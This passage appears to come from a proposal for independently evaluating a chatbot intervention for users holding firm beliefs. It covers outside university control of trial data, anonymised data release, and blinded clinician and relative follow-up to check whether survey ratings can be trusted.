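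An outside university should hold the list of which users are in which arm, run the preregistered analysis and have the right to publish whatever it finds. The OpenAI and MIT study allowed some outside scrutiny. University researchers took part, and OpenAI released the instructions for its classifiers. But OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis of more than 3 million private conversations.

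Simon and colleagues promised to release their data with identifying details removed. Chat logs are harder to anonymize because people describe their jobs, families and homes in them. The university could publish the ratings and counts for each arm and let approved researchers study the conversations on a secure system. Tools like Elangovan and colleagues' extension, which worked without help from OpenAI or Anthropic, could let outsiders check whether the chatbot showed the messages the company said it did.

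### Follow-up with clinical partners

Clinics should agree to take part before the live trial begins, so that reviewers have somewhere to send a participant who needs urgent care. The clinics could also test whether the survey answers can be trusted, because a user who has learned that a high rating leads to more questions might give a rating of 40 while still completely convinced.

After the one-month survey, clinicians who did not know which arm participants were in would interview some of them and rate how firmly they held the belief and how well they were coping. Interviewing about 175 people from each of two arms would be enough to detect an effect size of d = 0.3. With the participant's permission, researchers could also ask a relative about the participant's sleep and work, and whether they still talked about the belief. People close to a user often have something to report. Of the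 185 accounts Morrin and colleagues analysed, 90 came from someone other than the user, including 40 from parents, siblings or children and 27 from partners.

If the survey ratings fell but the clinicians and relatives noticed no change, users might only have learned what to say. The company should then return to the volunteer trials before offering the intervention more widely.
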